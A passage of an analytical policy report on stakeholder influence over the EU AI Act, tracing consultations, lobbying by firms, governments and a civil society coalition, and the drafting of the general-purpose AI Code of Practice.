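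### From the replies to the proposal

On 23 July 2020, six days after publishing a summary of the replies, the Commission released an inception impact assessment, a short paper that sets out options for a law before officials study them in detail. According to Wahl, it contained four options, ranging from soft law to binding requirements. The Commission accepted comments until 10 September and received more than 130, about a tenth as many as the White Paper consultation received.

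Officials then wrote the full impact assessment. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality control body for such studies, issued a negative opinion on 18 December 2020. It objected, among other things, that the draft did not explain why officials had discarded some options. Officials revised the text, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) allowed the department to proceed in a second opinion.

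The revised assessment explains why the Commission rejected several requests from civil society, including one for a complete ban on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Officials expanded these explanations because the Board had asked them to. The officials may have had the same reasons all along, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reasons led to the decisions or came afterwards.

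The final version sets the replies next to the options, so readers can compare them directly on three questions. The figures in the table come from the European Commission.

| Question | All respondents | Business | Proposal of April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should new duties apply only to high-risk AI? | 42.5% agreed, 30.6% had doubts | 51% of SMEs agreed, 21% disagreed; a clear majority of large companies agreed | Main duties for high-risk AI only |
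| What rules should apply to remote biometric identification in public spaces? | 28% wanted a ban, 29.2% wanted EU rules or guidelines first, 15% would allow it in certain cases | 22.4% wanted EU rules or guidelines first, 23.7% would allow it in certain cases, 30.2% had no opinion | Ban on certain uses, with exceptions for security; other uses count as high-risk |
| Who should check that AI meets the rules? | 62% wanted checks before and after sale, 28% an outside assessor, 21% self-assessment | Checks before and after sale, then self-assessment as second choice | Checks before and after sale; self-assessment for most high-risk AI outside regulated products |

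#### Limiting duties to high-risk AI

The proposal matched the most common answer on this question, which was also the answer businesses favoured. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it, and some warned of loopholes for applications classed as low-risk. The match is weak evidence of business influence because the White Paper had suggested the limit before anyone replied.

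The Commission later departed from the White Paper's two-step test, which would have classed an application as high-risk only if both its sector and its use within that sector were risky. Renda and colleagues found at least 19 position papers that called this test inadequate. At least five business associations and large companies opposed the reliance on sectors and preferred to judge each use in its context.

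The Commission dropped the sector test, even though the European Parliament wanted to keep one. The Commission argued that an application can be harmless in a risky sector, such as document management in the courts, and dangerous in a safe one. The critics had made a similar argument, but the Commission did not credit them.

The White Paper had proposed a voluntary label for AI that was not high-risk, but the Commission replaced it with voluntary codes of conduct. One of its stated reasons was that the label had "received mixed reactions in the stakeholder consultation". Its other reasons included the cost to small firms and possible confusion with the CE mark on regulated products. Even so, this is the clearest case of the replies affecting the proposal.

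Business got less of what it wanted on the definition of AI. The Commission started from the OECD's broad definition and added a list of techniques that it could update later. It rejected a definition limited to a single technology, such as machine learning, because that could quickly become outdated.

#### Remote biometric identification

No answer came near a majority overall, but opinion differed sharply between groups. Among citizens, 55.4% supported a ban, compared with 29.5% of civil society organisations. Citizens sent a third of all replies but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the support for a ban. Businesses were more permissive or had no view. Of the 34 business respondents that mentioned the technology in their position papers, only one wanted to prohibit it.

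The proposal was closest to allowing the technology in certain cases and under conditions, the option chosen by 15% of all respondents and 23.7% of business respondents. On a more generous reading, it also satisfied the 29.2% who wanted EU rules before anyone used such systems. The Commission rejected a complete ban because it would have prevented use against an imminent terrorist threat or to identify people suspected of serious crimes. It also rejected relying only on the general requirements for high-risk AI. Governments and police forces would make the same security argument, but their influence is hard to detect in a questionnaire filled in mainly by citizens, companies and NGOs.

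More than 60 NGOs also lobbied outside the questionnaire, sending the Commission an open letter that asked for a list of prohibitions. The Commission agreed to prohibit social scoring by public authorities, which the expert group had also recommended. It refused to prohibit predictive policing or the use of AI in border control and in allocating social security benefits, arguing that transparency, accuracy and human oversight would make these uses acceptable.

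#### Checks on compliance

The figures for this question add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The most common answer in every group was a combination of checks before and after sale, and the proposal provided for both. The disagreement was about who should carry out the check before sale.

The proposal kept outside assessment for AI in products whose safety laws already required it, such as medical devices. Remote biometric identification also needed an outside check unless the company had applied harmonised standards. Companies would assess most other high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, themselves. Business therefore got its second choice for much of the AI that could affect fundamental rights.

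Renda and colleagues counted 32 free-text answers in favour of independent external assessment. Many came from the coordinated NGO replies, but some carmakers also asked for it. In another 29 answers, respondents warned against burdensome procedures.

The Commission justified self-assessment by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. After consulting accreditation and standards bodies, Renda and colleagues similarly described qualified assessors as "in extremely short supply". Self-assessment would probably have been hard to avoid even if business had asked for something else. The Commission also rejected several NGOs' request for a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, because it considered the existing duty to assess the impact on data protection broad enough.

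### The 2021 feedback round

After publishing the proposal on 21 April 2021, the Commission invited comments on its text. Cooley's *EU's Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), a law firm's notice, gives a deadline of 22 June and says the Commission would summarise the feedback for Parliament and the Council. The round stayed open longer, and ICO's *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), from Britain's data protection regulator, lists a closing date of 6 August.

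This consultation drew about 300 replies, a quarter of the number in 2020. Respondents now had to comment on a long legal text without a questionnaire to guide them, which favours organisations that employ lawyers. The lack of a questionnaire also makes the replies harder to compare. Tallberg and colleagues chose the 2020 data for their study partly because that consultation was larger and included numerical answers.

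Some organisations disliked the proposal's exceptions for public security, while others thought the Commission was doing too little for innovation, according to *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a briefing from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Some respondents claimed success after the consultation. CIPL (2021), a data policy think tank partly funded by companies, was pleased that the proposal included several of its recommendations, above all a risk-based approach that regulated uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This would count as a win on a preference-attainment score, although the White Paper had already taken a risk-based approach and CIPL was at most one of several hundred respondents behind the result, since 42.5% had endorsed limiting new duties to high-risk AI.

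## Who influenced the AI Act after the Commission proposed it?

Formal consultation on the AI Act largely ended in August 2021, when the Commission stopped accepting comments on its proposal. Parliament and the Council then worked on the text for more than two years. Anyone who wanted to change it had to arrange meetings with the negotiators, send them amendments, publish open letters and find out what the latest draft contained, often from leaks.

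### Getting a hearing

Most of the published evidence on this period comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that wants to limit corporate influence on EU policy and so has an interest in finding it. But much of the group's work relies on company papers and official minutes that it obtained through freedom of information requests, and these documents are useful whatever one thinks of its conclusions.

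In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), one of the group's reports, a parliamentary assistant says that successful lobbyists often prefer to meet assistants because assistants do the drafting. The assistant said that a company like Microsoft has an office a hundred metres from Parliament and holds regular meetings, so it already has contacts when a new law is proposed. Lobbying of the Council is harder to trace because national diplomats do not have to declare whom they meet.

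Civil society organisations relied on personal contacts too. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with representatives of such organisations about the AI Act and a separate AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights body outside the EU. The researchers, master's students in Geneva, approached 17 organisations, and only six took part. They also started from a list of participants in the treaty talks, so they could not hear from groups that had been absent from those talks. Their interviews can show what obstacles existed but not how common they were.

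Some organisations exchanged WhatsApp messages with parliamentary assistants, but building such contacts took years and was difficult from outside Brussels. Lawyers who could draft amendments were expensive, and even finding out about deadlines took staff time. One interviewee said that invitations from the Commission could feel like a box-ticking exercise, though many officials were willing to listen. Many interviewees considered the AI Act process more inclusive than the treaty talks. They complained mainly about the trilogues, where they had no formal way to take part.

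### The coalition and four of its demands

EDRi, the digital rights network, coordinated a coalition that published the joint statement *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (Amnesty International, 2021) on 30 November 2021. The text refers to 114 organisations, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives the number as 119, excluding EDRi, probably because some signed late. The signatories included Human Rights Watch, a British union of app drivers, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.

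The coalition set nine goals for Parliament and the Council. It objected mainly that the proposal put duties on the companies that develop AI but few on the organisations that use it, and gave no rights to the people affected. Three of the demands in the table below come from the coalition's statement. The fourth, which opposes self-exemption, dates from 2023 because the Commission's proposal contained no such provision.

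| Demand | Proposal of April 2021 | Act as passed in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification in public, live or retrospective, for all users | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions | Article 5(1)(h): ban on live use by police, with exceptions | Lost |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment before any use of high-risk AI | No such duty | Article 27: duty for public services and a few private uses | Diluted |
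| Rights to complain and to an explanation | Neither | Articles 85 and 86: both, with limits | Complaints diluted, explanation mostly won |
| No self-exemption from the high-risk category | All listed uses count as high-risk | Article 6(3) and (4): providers may exempt their own systems | Lost |

#### Biometric identification in public

The coalition wanted the proposed ban to apply to everyone, not just the police, and to cover retrospective searches of recorded footage, with no exceptions. It nearly succeeded in Parliament. An interviewee told Ki and colleagues that Parliament had adopted a coalition's position on banning mass surveillance, but that it disappeared in the trilogues.

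Article 5(1)(h) allows police to use live identification to search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific threat to life, and to find suspects in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Act does not ban retrospective identification. In *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (Amnesty International, 2024), the coalition objected that police could easily get around the safeguards on retrospective identification.

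Governments seem to have done more than technology companies to defeat this demand. A 2021 presentation in the files of the Council of the EU described the proposed bans as deliberately narrow, so that they would be proportionate and not hinder innovation. Member states later asked for wide exceptions for policing and national security. *Packed with loopholes*, by ECNL, a legal organisation in the coalition, names law enforcement and security services alongside business lobbyists as the groups with great influence on the Act.

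The coalition did better on other prohibitions, which increased from four in the proposal to eight in the 2024 Act. New ones cover emotion recognition at work and in schools, some forms of predictive policing, and biometric categorisation (inferring a person's race, politics or sexual orientation from, for example, their face). The coalition had asked for bans on all of these, but without the Act's exceptions. It had also asked for the social scoring ban to cover private companies.

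*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly text, credits EDRi, Access Now and similar groups, along with official bodies such as the European Data Protection Board, with an important role in protecting fundamental rights in the Act. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had called in a joint opinion for the same prohibitions as the civil society coalition, which pointed this out in a letter reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU civil society organisations urge European Parliament to stand strong*. This official support matters for judging the coalition's influence, because lawmakers may have found it easier to follow the regulators.

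The coalition also understated one result. It wrote that the ban on biometric categorisation applies in workplaces and schools, but Article 5(1)(g) applies everywhere, with an exception for law enforcement.

#### Impact assessments

A fundamental rights impact assessment is a written analysis of whom an AI system could harm and how. The coalition wanted every organisation that uses high-risk AI to carry out an assessment before using the system and to publish it. The Commission had considered and rejected the idea before proposing the Act, but Parliament included it in its negotiating position.

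According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty to do a fundamental rights impact assessment applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private company that screens job applicants with AI does not need to do one, even though the Act classes such software as high-risk.

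Organisations must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. The coalition objected that organisations do not have to decide whether the risks are acceptable, or prevent them where possible. Late in the talks, negotiators also deleted a requirement to involve outsiders, including the people affected.

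Even in this form, Article 27 is the best evidence that the coalition changed the law. The coalition made the request early and in public, and repeated it in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* while governments were preparing their position. The Commission had explicitly refused the request, but the final text contains a recognisable version of it.

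Several of the coalition's other requests were also adopted with a narrower scope. The coalition wanted all AI to be accessible to people with disabilities, but the Act requires this only for high-risk AI. The Act also requires public authorities, but not private companies, to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database.

The assessments have not begun, because the postponement of the high-risk duties also covers them. Parliament approved the postponement in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament*, 2026). The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EDRi, Amnesty and seven other organisations had asked lawmakers to reject the amendment. They argued in Amnesty International's *AI Omnibus deal lawmakers should reject a rollback of AI safeguards* that it reopened protections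 they had fought hard for.

#### Complaints and explanations

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* describes exceptions, including for systems that help run roads or the supply of water and energy. The coalition had wanted the right to apply to all AI covered by the Act.

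The consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (BEUC, 2026) that it "successfully called for" the right to an explanation. The claim is plausible because the Commission's proposal contained no such right, but BEUC was one of many consumer and digital rights groups that had campaigned for one.

Article 85 allows anyone to complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The coalition had asked for a complaint from a public interest organisation to trigger an investigation, but the authority only has to take complaints into account. Public interest organisations do seem able to complain, although the coalition's 2024 verdict said they could not, because the article gives the right to "any natural or legal person" and an incorporated charity is a legal person. The coalition also asked for a right not to be subject to AI that breaks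 the law, but did not get it.

#### Self-exemption

In the Commission's proposal, an AI system was high-risk if its intended use appeared on a list, which included recruitment, credit scoring and access to welfare. Companies called this too blunt. Uber, for example, objected to classing all AI used in employment as high-risk without looking at individual cases, and wanted a way for systems to be taken off the lists. The coalition had also argued in 2021 that risk depends on context and that nobody can fully determine it in advance, but it concluded that lawmakers should be able to add to the lists more easily.

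Parliament and the Council each added an exemption to the Commission's list of high-risk systems. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by 118 organisations, describes both. The Council would have exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have exempted systems without a significant risk, but the developer would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to respond. The organisations wanted the original list back. They argued that companies would decide whether the law applied to them, that authorities lacked the staff to check those decisions, and that careful developers would be at a disadvantage.

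Parliament's lawyers also criticised the Commission's compromise in the trilogues because it left companies wide discretion. Negotiators agreed on the compromise in principle in October 2023, with some adjustments.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out the resulting rule. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. A program that finds duplicate job applications might qualify for this exemption, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Providers that rely on the exemption must document their reasons, register the system and show the documents to authorities on request.

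This is close to what Microsoft had asked for. Microsoft told governments that authorities lacked the resources to handle notifications, and that companies should assess their systems internally and disclose the assessment on request. The main difference is the duty to register. However, the Council's version didn't require companies to notify an authority either, so Microsoft may have been supporting a position that many governments already held.

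### Lobby meetings in 2023

BEUC and the other signatories blamed the self-exemption on corporate lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, written during the trilogues, tried to measure how much lobbying there was.

Members of Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 by the time of the count. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of these, or 67%, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%. Commissioners and other senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings, of which 84 were with business (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

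For the figures on Parliament, the Parltrack project downloaded the published records on 12 October 2023. The researchers searched the entries for "AI", "artificial intelligence" and similar terms in several languages, and then sorted the lobbyists into categories using public information. This method has several weaknesses:

- Only the members leading on a law for their political groups had to report meetings. For others it was voluntary, and assistants did not have to report at all.
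- The search picked up meetings on any aspect of AI. Corporate Europe Observatory went too far in its press release when it described them all as meetings on the AI Act.
- The figures for Parliament stop in mid-October, before the most heated weeks of the negotiations.
- There are no comparable records for the Council.

Missing reports could distort the percentages in either direction, but the gap is so large, especially at the Commission, that business very probably had far more meetings than civil society.

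It is less clear how much this mattered. Companies held two-thirds of the reported meetings in Parliament, yet Parliament adopted the ban on biometric surveillance and the impact assessments that the coalition wanted. One reason may be that lobbyists often meet politicians who already agree with them. In the group's earlier data, which run to January 2023, the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61% of meetings with industry but 23% of those with civil society. Some campaigners also had good access. BEUC had 18 meetings in that period and EDRi had 11, compared with 28 for Google and 14 for Microsoft.

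### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

None of the coalition's nine goals in 2021 mentioned general-purpose AI, which the Commission had also left out of its proposal. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission at first saw no need to define such systems "as only high-risk use is regulated".

Governments began discussing general-purpose AI systems a year before ChatGPT appeared. Schyns dates the first mention of these systems in a Council text to November 2021. In the first half of 2022, France, which then chaired the Council, proposed that developers should check such systems against a lighter version of the high-risk rules. Some governments agreed, while others wanted to keep these systems out of the law.

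Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to developers. It argued that general-purpose systems are not high-risk in themselves and that some requirements, such as those on data governance, would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, the next chair of the Council, that nobody could comply with the high-risk rules without knowing what a tool was for. Both companies wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that use a model for a particular purpose.

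OpenAI made a similar case in a lobbying paper in 2022, shortly before it released ChatGPT. TIME reported in 2023 that the company had told officials GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

A developer cannot test a model for every job a customer may give it, but the customer often cannot inspect or correct the training data, which may be the source of a bias. If the law puts every duty on the customer, a small software firm has to answer for faults that only Google or OpenAI could repair. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, advised its members against signing an industry letter in September 2022 that asked the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. In the letter, BSA, a software association that Microsoft helped to create, warned that the rules would impose disproportionate duties on developers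 large and small.

That same month, the US government said in an unofficial paper for the Czech presidency that applying the Act's risk management duties to all providers of general-purpose AI would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible.

The Council postponed the decision. Its December 2022 position would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but only after the Commission had done a study, held a consultation and specified the details in an implementing act. Schyns considers this a win for the large technology companies, but it was at most a partial one, because Microsoft had asked that there be no section on general-purpose AI.

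### Parliament's rules and the companies' response

ChatGPT's success made the issue urgent in Parliament. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the negotiations there, proposed classifying as high-risk AI systems that write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Members reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month in the count.

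Parliament's position of June 2023 instead proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", a term from Stanford University for models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. It did not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. Developers of foundation models would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

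Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change of approach to lobbying. This is possible, but members may also have accepted Voss's point that a general high-risk label would cover too much. EDRi criticised the new rules as too narrow, while many companies considered them too strict. A Stanford study from this period found that the leading developers largely failed to meet the rules, particularly on copyright and energy use.

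Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, and later withdrew the threat. More than 150 European companies signed an open letter warning of disproportionate costs and liability, and of a productivity gap with the United States. In DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), trade associations said they supported the Act's aims and risk-based approach, but argued that some amendments would work against both.

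During the trilogues, Google, Microsoft and Meta sent detailed requests to national governments. Meta's 134-page document copied the negotiators' four-column format, with "Meta's suggestion" in the last column. Microsoft seems to have had inside information. On 13 October, it updated its position to ask for rules on only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for them.

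### France, Germany and Italy

By autumn 2023 the strongest opposition came from three governments. France, whose presidency had proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, now called Parliament's version too strict. The country chairing the Council has to seek compromises, so the earlier text may not have reflected French preferences. But France also had a new company to protect. Mistral AI, founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks, and the government hoped it would become a European rival to OpenAI.

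Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and ran its relations with the EU. He argued that the rules would in effect prevent Europe from developing its own large language models. Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha, a start-up that had recently raised $500 million. After French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, German economy minister Robert Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". He said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home, and stressed the Act's risk-based approach.

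In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory says that Habeck sounded like a tech spokesperson and that O played a key role in the French government's opposition. The timing and O's connections support the second claim. However, ministers who want a national AI industry need little persuading to oppose rules that its founders call fatal, so the companies' influence is hard to separate from the governments' own aims. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubted the strategy itself because he expected that Europeans would mostly build applications on American models.

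In November, the three governments jointly backed codes of conduct instead of binding rules, which led Parliament's negotiators to walk out of a meeting. For some weeks it looked as if the whole Act might fail.

### The December deal and the origin of the Code

The EU institutions reached a deal in December 2023, after 37 hours of talks according to Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short*. The deal made the duties for general-purpose AI models binding, which was the main thing France, Germany and Italy had opposed.

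The large American companies had mixed results as well. They failed to remove the duty to disclose information about training data, which Microsoft had called disproportionate and Google unnecessary. Google had also asked negotiators to reject the extra tier for advanced models, but they kept it. Microsoft had wanted to delete references to independent experts, and Article 55 does not require outside testing. Providers must document their models' energy consumption but not their wider environmental impact, which is close to Microsoft's request to focus on energy efficiency. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded before the deal that the companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing rules for foundation models, but the final Act included such rules.

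The three governments probably influenced Article 56, on codes of practice. They had proposed codes as a substitute for legal duties, and the deal made codes a way of meeting those duties. As a fallback, the article kept an implementing act by the Commission, which had been part of the Council's December 2022 plan. The negotiators met in private, and it is not clear from the positions published beforehand who suggested this combination. It allowed Parliament to say that it had secured binding rules, and the governments to say that industry would help work out the details.

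Those details included points the two sides had just failed to agree on, above all whether anyone outside the company should test a model.

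## How was the general-purpose AI Code of Practice drafted?

The December 2023 deal gave the AI Office nine months from the AI Act's entry into force to have a code written, but lawmakers did not decide who should write it. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite model providers to participate, while civil society organisations and others may support the process. Recital 116, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also makes consultation optional. The AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult with civil society organisations" and others, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 116* page.

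All these verbs are permissive, so the AI Office could have asked the companies for a first draft and shown it to everyone else later, or given everyone the same role from the start. The duty to aim for codes that take due account of all parties' interests limits that freedom only a little, because it concerns the result and not the procedure. The article places the national authorities alongside the model providers, but they contributed nothing, apparently because none was operating before the drafting ended.

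### The disinformation code as a precedent

The EU had tried codes of practice before. Online platforms and the advertising industry wrote the first Code of Practice on Disinformation themselves in 2018. Zenner and Kutterer write in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* that many auditors had the impression that the companies had committed to the minimum and acted too late. After a critical review, the Commission pushed the companies to do more, brought civil society organisations into the talks and pressed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. A stronger version followed in 2022.

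Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer write that the AI Office used the experience with disinformation as a blueprint for the code. They also credit Commissioner Thierry Breton in particular with suggesting codes for AI models, so the idea may not have come from France, Germany and Italy alone. Zenner worked on the AI Act negotiations and ran the office of Axel Voss, the German conservative who had objected to Parliament's early plan for general-purpose AI. Kutterer was a consultant who also advised SaferAI, an AI safety organisation.

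*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis, considers the codes of conduct under EU data protection law a closer model than the disinformation code, because companies can also use those to show a regulator that they comply. That comparison is fair for legal function, but the disinformation code is more relevant to the drafting, because the Commission had learned from it what to expect when companies write their own commitments. Even in 2022, the signatories kept control of that code's text. The AI Office went further with the general-purpose AI code and had it written by people who would not have to comply with it.

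### The letter of July 2024

Wide participation does not seem to have been the original plan. Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission's rush to build codes of practice* described model providers as "in the driver's seat" of the drafting. A group of members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators on the Act, objected in a letter to the Commission. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reported on 11 July that the members feared providers would "define concrete practices on their own terms". They also argued that such a code would carry less weight outside the EU, and asked for a process that included civil society, academics and a wider range of companies.

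Breton replied that participation would be by open call, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (2024). When the call came out, ANSA (2024) described it as a turning point. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli attributes the change to "substantive public and political pressure".

The letter was probably part of that pressure, but it is hard to say how much it changed. Accounts of the first plan come from the press and from people who disliked it. The members objected to a plan to involve only model providers "initially", so the AI Office may have meant to consult others later. The press also reported Breton's reply on the same day as the letter, which would be quick for a policy change that officials had not already considered. Part of the original plan survived, because model providers still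 got separate workshops with the chairs.

### A consultation and a call for participants

On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office opened a public consultation on what the Code should contain and invited applications to join the plenary. Organisations and experts had to join the plenary to comment on the drafts.

The consultation had sections on transparency and copyright, systemic risk, and later reviews of the Code. CAIDP's *European AI Office Launches Key Initiatives for Trustworthy General Purpose AI Models*, a summary by a digital policy group, also mentions a "carte blanche" section for any other suggestions. In its background note, the European AI Office (2024) particularly encouraged submissions from civil society, rightsholders and academics, the groups that the members of Parliament had feared it would leave out.

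Respondents originally had until 10 September. Ten trade associations, including DOT Europe and BSA, complained that six weeks during the summer recess was too short and asked for at least two more weeks, as Kroet reported in *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation* (2024). The AI Office extended the deadline to 18 September.

The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) reports almost 430 submissions. The White Paper questionnaire drew about three times as many replies, but its subject was broader and respondents had almost four months instead of seven weeks. The submissions were still important because the chairs were to base the first draft on them.

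Applicants for the plenary had even less time, with a deadline of 25 August, less than four weeks after the call and during the European holiday season. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* set different conditions for each kind of applicant.

| Applicant | Required link to the EU | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Existing or planned operations | Must meet the Act's definition of a provider |
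| Downstream providers and other industry organisations | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the Code |
| Civil society and rightsholders' organisations | An establishment or physical presence | A legitimate interest; must represent a group that the Code affects |
| Academics, independent experts and expert organisations | None | Proven expertise in the subject of at least one working group |

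Organisations also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists.

These conditions were easier for some applicants to meet than for others. An AI company from California could qualify by releasing a model at home and taking real steps towards entering the EU market, such as appointing a legal representative, whereas a Californian campaign group needed a physical presence in the EU. The group's staff could still apply as individual experts, and a group that did research could try to qualify as an expert organisation. Individual authors and small publishers could not take part as rightsholders unless they also represented others. The AI Office advised them to work through an organisation that did.

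The AI Office checked the applications but has not announced whether it rejected any. It probably rejected few, because almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied and nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting, although some organisations may have sent more than one person.

### Choosing the chairs

Independent experts could volunteer as chairs on the same application form. The AI Office looked for expertise in the subject of a working group and for experience with tasks such as moderating large discussions or summarising many submissions. Candidates had to declare their interests and could not have any financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. The AI Office did not pay the chairs, though it expected them to work every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods. Such terms favour people whose university or institute continues to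 pay them.

Before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer argued that choosing the chairs was critical because they would be "de facto pen holders". They wanted strong EU representation but also some internationally renowned experts, since many leading AI safety experts work outside the EU. Three members of Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the working group leaders, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

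The AI Office announced its choice on 30 September 2024, the day of the first plenary meeting. Most of the 13 worked at institutions outside the EU, in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their backgrounds were mostly in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for the copyright rules were lawyers. The best known was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

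| Working group | Subject | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical measures to reduce systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Risk management and governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

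Participants could join as many working groups as they liked. Groups 2, 3 and 4 dealt with the duties of the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Group 1 covered the duties of every model provider. It combined transparency and copyright, which have little in common, and by January 2025 it was holding separate meetings on each.

The AI Office had planned to make one chair responsible for coordinating the whole text but never did. The groups' drafts diverged in style and structure as the work went on, and the final Code has three chapters by different authors.

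The kick-off plenary took place online, like nearly all the later meetings, and only admitted participants could attend. The AI Office presented initial results from the consultation, which had closed 12 days earlier (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 people took part in this meeting, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's later total of over 1,400 participants. The larger figure may include people who only answered the consultation.

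### From the first draft to the second

*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a note from Parliament's research service, dates the start of drafting to July 2024, when the AI Office opened the call. The AI Office announced the chairs two months later. The chairs give October 2024 as the start of their work. By the time they finished the first draft, they had the consultation replies and had met model providers in a workshop on 23 October.

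The chairs published the 36-page *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) on 14 November, about a week later than planned. They explained that they had deliberately left it incomplete because they had not had time to work out the details carefully and wanted broad agreement on structure and principles first. They omitted most of the key performance indicators, which were meant to set out how a company could show that it had carried out a measure.

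The chairs also asked participants open questions, such as who would be a suitable outside evaluator of a model and how to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. CSIS points out that only the copyright section had no such questions. People who wanted to influence that section had to respond to proposals that the chairs had already developed further.

The AI Office then ran the following steps:

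- From 18 to 21 November, the working groups met online, one group a day. The chairs presented their part of the draft. Participants commented, questioned the chairs and answered the chairs' own questions in interactive polls.
- On 22 November, the full plenary heard a summary of what the groups had discussed.
- By noon on 28 November, participants and observers had to send written comments through a form on Futurium, a Commission website.
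- Over the same weeks, the chairs considered comments that model providers had made in their workshops. They also presented their work to national experts on 27 November, to the AI Board on 10 December and to a working group of the European Parliament on 11 December.
- On 19 December, the chairs published the second draft.

The comment period ended two weeks after the draft was published but only one week after the last group meeting, so an organisation that wanted to consult its members after hearing the chairs had only a few working days to do so. Governments also joined the discussion late. The AI Board's steering group on general-purpose AI first met on 27 November, when a complete draft of the Code already existed.

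The chairs received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs had three weeks to read the submissions, discuss them with one another and the AI Office, and write the next draft, which ran to 66 pages. Consultancies working for the Commission supported the drafting. Two campaign groups later complained to the European Ombudsman that these firms had conflicts of interest, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025).

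### Who decided what went in

The chairs wrote the Code with comments from participants, and nobody voted on the drafts. The AI Office had asked participants to look for common ground and promised that the final text would reflect their submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into practice convincingly. The European standards bodies must seek consensus when they write harmonised standards, but the chairs did not have to. The chairs sometimes adopted rules that most participants opposed.

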